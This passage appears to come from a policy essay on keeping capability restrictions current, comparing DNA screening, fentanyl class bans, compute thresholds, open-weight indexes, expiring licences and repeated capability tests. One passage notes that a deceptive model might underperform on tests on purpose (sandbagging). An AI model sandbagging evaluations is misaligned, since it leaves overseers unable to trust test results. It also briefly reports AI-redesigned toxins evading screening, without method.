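Shorter sequences produce more false alarms because dangerous microbes share many ordinary genes with harmless relatives, and a short piece of such a gene often isn't enough to tell which microbe it came from. These matches aren't due to chance, since there are 4^50, or about 10^30, possible sequences of 50 letters. Somebody has to examine each flagged order, which costs the company money and delays the customer.

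The shorter length has little legal force. A 2024 White House framework would have required federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen, and it included the same move to 50 letters. In May 2025 President Trump ordered his science office to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, but the deadline passed without a replacement. No federal law then required every supplier to screen, so a company could ignore the guidance and sell to privately funded customers.

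Screening also depends on how well companies do it. In a test that MIT researchers reported in 2024, 36 of 38 suppliers shipped disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. Wittmann, Horvitz and colleagues showed in *Science* in 2025 that AI tools could redesign known toxins so that screening software often missed them. After updates, the software caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work. The researchers did not make the redesigned toxins, so nobody knows how many would have been poisonous. Lowering the minimum length for screening would not have solved this problem, because the redesigned sequences no longer closely resembled the originals. Machines that make DNA on a laboratory bench could weaken screening further, unless their manufacturers build it into them.

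### From named fentanyl variants to a chemical class

Fentanyl is a legal but tightly controlled painkiller and anaesthetic. A chemist can change a small part of the molecule and get a different substance that is often just as potent. When American law named each banned substance separately, a new variant was not banned until the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) added it to the list. Alpha-methylfentanyl appeared in California around 1980, and other variants followed once the DEA had banned it.

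Congress tried to solve this in 1986 with a law against analogues, substances "substantially similar" to banned ones in structure and effect and meant for human consumption. Prosecutors had to prove the similarity and the intended use again in each case, usually with chemists testifying on both sides. The DEA could also ban a new substance temporarily, but only after the substance had appeared. The agency issued these bans for acetylfentanyl in 2015, butyrylfentanyl and furanylfentanyl in 2016, and acrylfentanyl in 2017, while sellers moved from one to the next.

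In February 2018 the DEA temporarily banned the whole class of fentanyl variants. The ban lists five kinds of change to the fentanyl molecule, such as replacing one ring with another. A substance with one or more of these changes is illegal even if nobody has made it yet. With just ten options for each kind of change, including no change, the definition would cover 10^5 − 1 = 99,999 variants. Congress extended the ban repeatedly and made it permanent with the HALT Fentanyl Act in July 2025.

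GAO reported in 2021 that law-enforcement encounters with these fentanyl variants fell from 7,058 in 2016–2017 to 787 in 2018–2019. The ban probably helped, but China, where many of the variants came from, introduced its own class-wide ban in May 2019. Drug makers had also found that they could sell ordinary fentanyl, which was already illegal. The broader ban closed a legal gap but did not make the drug supply safer. American deaths from synthetic opioids, mostly fentanyl itself, rose from about 28,000 in 2017 to more than 70,000 in 2021.

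Some sellers also switched to opioids outside the class. Nitazenes, which a Swiss company developed in the 1950s, can be at least as strong as fentanyl, but a definition based on fentanyl's structure doesn't cover them because theirs is different. Controlling a whole class still makes evasion harder, because chemists have to find a new family of drugs instead of a new variant.

Drug law controls the fentanyl molecule itself, and there is no good point at which to cut off the supply. A small workshop can make an enormous number of doses, and a package small enough to mail can be worth a great deal of money. Governments also control the chemicals used to make fentanyl, but producers can substitute others. The DEA can add a substance to the controlled list quickly, but the permanent definition of the class is up to Congress.

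A dangerous substance left out of the class can kill people before anyone bans it, while including a harmless one can send someone to prison. Dealing in 100 grams of a mixture containing a variant carries a minimum sentence of ten years. When the government tested a small sample of variants, some had little or no opioid activity. The Biden administration had proposed a quicker way to remove such substances from the class, but Congress did not include it in the 2025 law, although that law did make research on the class easier.

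### Why some lines lasted

The line on enriched uranium survived the spread of centrifuge designs because the material remained scarce and hard to make. Fentanyl variants are neither scarce nor hard to make, and the law kept up with them only by covering substances that did not yet exist. The overdose figures show that a legal category can last in this way while doing little to reduce the harm.

Regular review helps less than one might expect. Reviews were required for both the satellite limit for Israel and the select agent list, yet both went years without a needed change. The satellite restrictions of 2020 did end roughly on time, because they expired unless somebody defended them. However, an expiry date can only remove restrictions. This suits satellite images, where foreign supply makes old restrictions useless, but it would be dangerous for anthrax, where a late review could let controls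 lapse while they are still needed.

The table adds the computer and encryption limits for comparison.

| Case | Physical scarcity | Cost of copying | Outside supply | Direction of the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast computers | High at first, then low | High for a single fast machine, lower for a cluster | Limited for single machines, wide for parts | Raised repeatedly |
| Encryption | None | Almost nothing | Wide by the late 1990s | Raised, then largely abandoned |
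| Satellite images | High for satellites, none for images | Almost nothing for an image, high for a satellite | Wide for most types | Loosened as foreign supply grew |
| Enriched uranium | High | Low for designs, very high for material | A few states | Unchanged at 20% |
| Listed pathogens | Moderate, as many occur in nature | Low with a live sample, high without one | Nature and foreign laboratories | Both ways, entry by entry |
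| Synthetic DNA | Moderate, as suppliers are limited | Low and falling | Suppliers that don't screen, benchtop machines | Tightened on paper, from 200 letters to 50 |
| Fentanyl variants | Low | Low for a trained chemist | Wide | Widened from named substances to a class |

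## Ways to keep a line up to date

A government has to lower a compute line as algorithms improve if it wants to cover models with the same dangerous capability, but raise it as training runs grow if it wants to cover only the few leading models. Better algorithms alone create part of this conflict. Heim and Koessler point out that they also let start-ups and academics train capable models, so a falling line brings more small developers under the rules.

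Suppose that a model first needs 10^26 operations to be able to break into a hospital's network, and that the largest training run at that date is also 10^26. Algorithmic progress then cuts the compute needed threefold a year, while the largest run grows fourfold a year. After t years the capability takes

C(t) = 10^26 / 3^t

operations, and a line that covers only models within a factor of ten of the largest run is at

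F(t) = 10^25 × 4^t.

| Month | Compute needed for the capability (C) | One-tenth of the largest run (F) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| 6 | 5.8 × 10^25 | 2.0 × 10^25 |
| 12 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 4.0 × 10^25 |
| 24 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^26 |

To catch every capable model without covering models far behind the leaders, a line has to lie between F and C. Such a line exists for about 11 months, until 12^t = 10. After that, any line will cover models far behind the leaders or miss some capable ones. If efficiency improves tenfold a year instead of threefold, such a line exists for only seven and a half months.

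The line may not have to fall as fast as C. Heim and Koessler treat the rate of algorithmic progress as the upper limit on how quickly the line should drop, because hospitals may get better at defending themselves, or officials may learn that the models are less dangerous than they feared.

*Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), which Heim co-wrote for the European Commission's research service, favors raising the line over time. It advises regulators to use compute only to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and to lower the line only as a last resort. In the example, cutting the line from 10^26 to 1.1 × 10^25 after two years would cover many older models that were trained with worse algorithms and can't break into anything. Officials could exempt models trained before a certain date, but that would make the rule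 more complicated.

This is good advice for a rule meant to keep regulators informed about what the leading developers are doing. It is less useful for an access tier, which fails if anyone can buy a dangerous model because its developer trained it efficiently.

### Reviews by officials

The European Commission can change the EU's line of 10^25 by itself through a delegated act, though the European Parliament and the member governments then have at least three months to object. Under Article 51(3), reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, the Commission "shall" amend the line when developments such as better algorithms or hardware make that necessary. But the article sets no review date, so the Commission also decides when a change is necessary.

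In *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in July that the Commission would brief governments that September on its plans for the threshold. France and Germany wanted it raised to reduce the burden on their own companies, and experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. Nine months later, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission still had not committed to one. The Commission had the power to revise the threshold but no deadline for doing so.

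The article also lists more efficient hardware as a reason for the Commission to move the line, which is odd. Heim and Koessler note that such hardware lets more developers afford to train a model with 10^25 operations, but doesn't make that model any more or less dangerous. The article leaves out two better reasons: improved knowledge of which models are risky and changes in how well society can cope with them.

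California requires regular reviews of its line, but the reviewers can only recommend changes. The state's Department of Technology must make recommendations every year, with the first due by 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety, Transparency Regulation* (2025). Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that these go to the legislature and cover the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The legislature would then have to pass a bill, and new Californian laws normally take effect the following January. A recommendation made at the start of 2027 would therefore usually change the line in 2028 at the earliest. In the hospital example, the compute needed for the capability would have fallen by two-thirds in the meantime.

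The department's evidence includes federal and international standards and feedback from stakeholders, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). Developers will probably supply much of that feedback because they know the most and have the most to gain. American officials relied on manufacturers' forecasts when they raised the computer export limit in 2002, and most of the machines forecast arrived late or never came.

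Developers could also time their training runs around a fixed schedule, Erben and colleagues warn. The line has to suit the end of each period between reviews as well as the beginning, so officials who review it every six months must allow for the largest runs doubling in size. Training runs take two to six months, and developers need to know which rules will apply when they finish. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators publish a non-binding forecast of how the line will change.

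They would prefer a permanent body of experts that could move the line whenever the evidence changed. This would be much faster than an annual review, but the body would need skilled staff, and a developer could find halfway through a training run that its model had become subject to the rules.

### A line tied to the largest training run

Kumar and Manning describe a line that moves without anyone having to choose a new value. Every three months, the regulator would look up the largest existing model. Any model trained in the next three months with at least a tenth of that model's compute would fall under the rules.

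In one forecast, a relative line would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. But the forecast's median totals imply that the number of new models above 10^25 FLOP would rise from about 22 in 2025 to 48 in 2028. A regulator with a fixed staff would find the relative line easier to manage.

But the count stays steady largely because of how the forecast is built. Kumar and Manning project the total compute available for training and assume that the largest run each year takes between 5% and 50% of it. They draw that share from the same distribution every year and spread compute across smaller models in a similar pattern, so growth in the total hardly affects how many models are close to the largest. In their historical data, the number of models within a factor of ten of the largest was 7 in 2020, 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023. Their 90% interval for 2028 runs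 from 7 to 35, so a regulator that hires enough people for 15 models could easily have 30 to handle.

The regulator also has to know how much compute the leading developer used, which companies now rarely publish. Erben and colleagues worry that leading laboratories could choose what to disclose to move the line. Even an honest announcement can exempt dangerous models. Suppose that in month 12 of the hospital example one company completes a run of 2 × 10^27 operations, five times the expected maximum. The line jumps from 4 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, and the rules no longer cover new models trained with 10^26 operations, although such models are as dangerous as before.

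Heim and Koessler would therefore let regulators overrule a line that moves automatically. This is sensible, but it brings back some of the delay the automatic rule was supposed to avoid.

### A line tied to the best open-weight model

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 tied its controls on model weights to the most advanced open-weight model. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, a closed model less powerful than that one was exempt even if its developer had used more than 10^26 operations to train it. In principle, this kind of link is the fastest way to correct a line that restricts too much, because the restricted tier shrinks the day somebody publishes a better open-weight model.

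Officials have to decide which of two models is more powerful, and the answer depends on the task. GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview at building browser exploits but was probably worse at carrying out a whole attack. An index based on overall ability could exempt a closed model that is weaker on average but better at the task the tier is meant to restrict.

A developer could also start from an open-weight model and improve it. According to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, the resulting model became subject to control only if the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25% of the compute used to train the most advanced open-weight model, whichever was higher. If the most advanced open-weight model took 2 × 10^26 operations, a company could add up to 5 × 10^25 and keep the result both closed and exempt. That allowance is generous, given how much Z.ai says it improved GLM-5.3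 through post-training alone.

The most serious weakness is that a single reckless release can lift the restriction on every comparable closed model. Suppose five companies each restrict access to a model that can break into hospital networks. A sixth then publishes the weights of an equally capable model without testing it. The first five are now allowed to sell theirs to anyone.

This result is defensible for attackers who can run the open-weight model, because the five closed models no longer add to the risk from them. But a very large model may need dozens of expensive chips, and many people who can't run one could use a cheap hosted product. The five companies may keep some safeguards of their own, but the index no longer requires them to.

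An index also gives people a reason to release models. A company could release an older model to remove the controls on a closed product of similar strength, and a hostile government could pay for a release that weakened another country's restrictions. Officials could reduce these problems by comparing models on the dangerous task itself, and by waiting to lift a restriction until two independent developers have published an equivalent model or until defenders have had a few weeks to prepare. Each condition would keep some restrictions in place after they stop being useful.

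### Restrictions that expire

A restriction with an expiry date ends unless officials make a case for renewing it. The American limits on satellite images worked this way, and most lapsed when the military had to justify them again.

An expiring licence puts the burden on the company, which has to apply again when the licence runs out, while the restriction itself stays in force. Under the U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), export licences would generally have lasted four years, or one year for certain items.

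The main difficulty is choosing how long a restriction should last. Suppose that an open-weight substitute arrives at random, after five months on average. The chance that none has arrived by month T is

e^(−T/5).

With a six-month term, the restriction would expire before a substitute existed in about 30% of cases and would outlast its usefulness by an average of 2.5 months. With a one-year term, it would expire too early in only 9% of cases but would outlast its usefulness by an average of 7.5 months. A short term therefore makes more sense when officials can renew it quickly and reliably.

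Renewal can also become a habit, because an official who lets a restriction lapse may be blamed for an attack but is unlikely to be blamed for extending the restriction by another year.

### Repeated capability tests

Testing models directly for a dangerous ability avoids the conflict between raising and lowering a compute line. If testers ask every new model to break into a simulated hospital network, they can catch a capable model however little compute its developer used. One round of testing may take days or weeks.

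It is difficult to prove that a model lacks an ability, and Heim and Koessler mention that a deceptive model might underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. The tests also need a model that already exists, so a regulator cannot use them to decide which training runs to watch.

Whoever maintains the test also has to notice when real networks change and update the test to match. If hospitals replace their old software, a model that defeats the simulated network may be harmless to real ones. The Federation of American Scientists concedes that the outside assessors it wants for the American framework would take extra time and money, but thinks this is manageable because the research centres it has in mind already work under government contracts.

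An ordinary capability test also doesn't measure whether people could get the same capability from another model. If testers never check the best open-weight model, they will keep restricting a closed model even when it adds no risk beyond what the open one already poses.

### Five rules on one timeline

The hospital example can be used to compare the rules. At month 0 a company completes a closed model that can break into hospital networks, which the table calls the original. At month 5 a foreign developer publishes an open-weight equivalent. At month 20 a domestic start-up trains a closed model with the same ability on 2 × 10^25 operations. Leading developers continue to release larger and stronger closed models throughout. The rules work as follows:

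- Scheduled review: the line starts at 10^26. Officials begin a review at month 12 and raise the line to 4 × 10^26 from month 18.
- Relative line: officials reset the line to one-tenth of the largest run every three months and, unlike in Kumar and Manning's version, apply it to old models as well as new ones.
- Open-weight index: only closed models more capable than the best open-weight model are restricted.
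- Expiry: the line stays at 10^26, but each model's restriction ends after 12 months unless officials renew it. They do not renew it if an open equivalent exists.
- Repeated tests: every six months, testers check which models can break into the simulated network, and all of those are restricted.

The last column shows how long the original stays restricted after anyone can download an equivalent.

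| Rule | Month 0 | Month 6 | Month 12 | Month 24 | Restriction after month 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled review | Original | Original, newer leading models | Original, newer leading models | Only models above 4 × 10^26 | 13 months |
| Relative line | Original, weaker models above 10^25 | Original, others above 2 × 10^25 | Original, others above 4 × 10^25 | Only models above 1.6 × 10^26 | 16 months |
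| Open-weight index | Original | Only models better than the open equivalent | Only models better than the best open one | Only models better than the best open one | None |
| Expiry | Original | Original, newer leading models | Newer leading models | Leading models from the past year | 7 months |
| Repeated tests | Original | Original, newer capable models | Original, newer capable models | Original, newer capable models, start-up's model | No end |

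None of the rules restricts the open-weight equivalent. The index responds to it immediately, at least in theory. Expiry is the next fastest, and the review and the relative line both take over a year. The relative line lifts the restriction on the original at month 21, but only because other companies have trained much larger models, and it would have done so even if nobody had published an equivalent.

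Only the repeated tests catch the start-up's model. Missing it does little harm in this case, because anyone can already download a model with the same ability. But if no such open model existed, the start-up could be selling the only unrestricted model able to attack hospitals, and the two rules that still use a fixed compute line would not cover it.

A combination of these rules would probably work better than any one alone. Restrictions could last six months, and officials could renew them only after testing the closed model and the best open-weight one side by side on the dangerous task. In the example, the restriction on the original would end at month 6, one month after the equivalent appeared. If no equivalent had appeared, the comparison would have given officials a good reason to renew it. The drawback is that every restricted model would need careful testing twice a year.

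### Moving the control elsewhere

When a capability has spread, a government can keep the line where it is and control something else an attacker needs. Erben and colleagues think regulators should usually try other tools before lowering a compute line.

To make a biological weapon, an attacker needs DNA and laboratory equipment as well as instructions. Pilz and colleagues suggest controls on the DNA and equipment, which would still apply if anyone could get the instructions. A supplier can screen orders without knowing whether a customer used a model, or which one. But an attacker can order from the least careful supplier, and screening doesn't prevent attacks that need no physical material.

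Large cloud companies could also help control access, because a few of them own much of the world's AI hardware. Pilz and colleagues propose that these companies check who their customers are, watch for suspicious activity and be ready to shut down a model that is causing harm. The U.S. Department of Commerce planned a similar check for training, in which a cloud company that helped a customer from outside the partner countries train a controlled model was supposed to ask whether the customer intended to export it. Such checks miss attackers who have their own hardware.

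A government can also regulate uses. The law can forbid anyone to break into a hospital's network, with or without AI, and require security firms to get the owner's written permission before testing one. These rules don't need updating when models improve, and they don't restrict harmless uses. However, they work mainly after someone has broken them, and they are hard to enforce against people in other countries.

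Stronger defences remain useful after a tier has eroded, and they can draw on the leading developers' better models. Pilz and colleagues expect that advantage to be largest against individuals with little computing power and much smaller against a state. Using those models for defence also carries risks. A model that protects a hospital in real time may need direct access to its network and permission to act without human approval, and a system that protects people from manipulation might have to read their private messages.

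Open-weight models are already good at finding flaws in web applications, so for a capability like this, better defences and rules on use are probably the only options left. In biology, a government can still usefully intervene at the supplier, so it has less reason to rely entirely on restricting the model.

### How to judge an existing tier

The following procedure is for existing tiers. Someone other than the developer or the agency that set the line should carry it out, since both have reasons to defend their earlier decision. An annual check is too infrequent in cybersecurity, where most measured lags have been between four and eight months. Heim and Koessler recommended reviewing the American compute threshold at least every couple of months.

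1. Name the harm. "Cyber risk" is too vague to test. "A criminal with little training takes over a small company's website" identifies an attacker, a target and a task.

2. Find the nearest unrestricted substitute for that attacker. It may be an open-weight model, a foreign hosted model, an older model in a better harness or an ordinary hacking tool. A model that fills 35 expensive chips is a substitute for a state but not for most individuals.

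3. Measure the gap on the task itself. Testers should give both models the same budget and equally good tools, and use the restricted model as an approved customer would. They should also record what the substitute costs to run and how much skill it takes. If repeated tests find no clear difference, the tier is no longer withholding much.

4. Estimate what more delay would achieve. Suppose half of the exposed flaws are still open, defenders fix half of the remainder every five months, and the restricted model will probably stay ahead for another three. The delay would let them fix a further 0.5 × (1 − 2^(−3/5)), or about 17% of the original flaws, if no new ones appeared. Against this the reviewer has to set the legitimate users who go without the model during those three months. If a substitute has already arrived, the delay gains almost nothing.

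5. Keep, move or remove the line. Keep it if the gap is real and defenders are using the time, and set a date for the next check. Move it if only part of the restricted ability is still scarce, or if a supplier or compute provider now offers a better point of control. Remove it if the substitute is as good for the attackers who matter.

If reviewers had applied this to cyber tiers in November 2026, they would probably have removed restrictions on finding flaws in web applications, where open-weight models seemed to have caught up, but kept the restriction on adapting a difficult exploit to a new server, where open-weight models had not.

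A reviewer considering the restriction on help with biological weapons would get stuck at the third step, because neither the British nor the American institute has provided a measurement. Since a mistaken release could do so much harm, the reviewer should keep the restriction for now and have somebody measure the gap.
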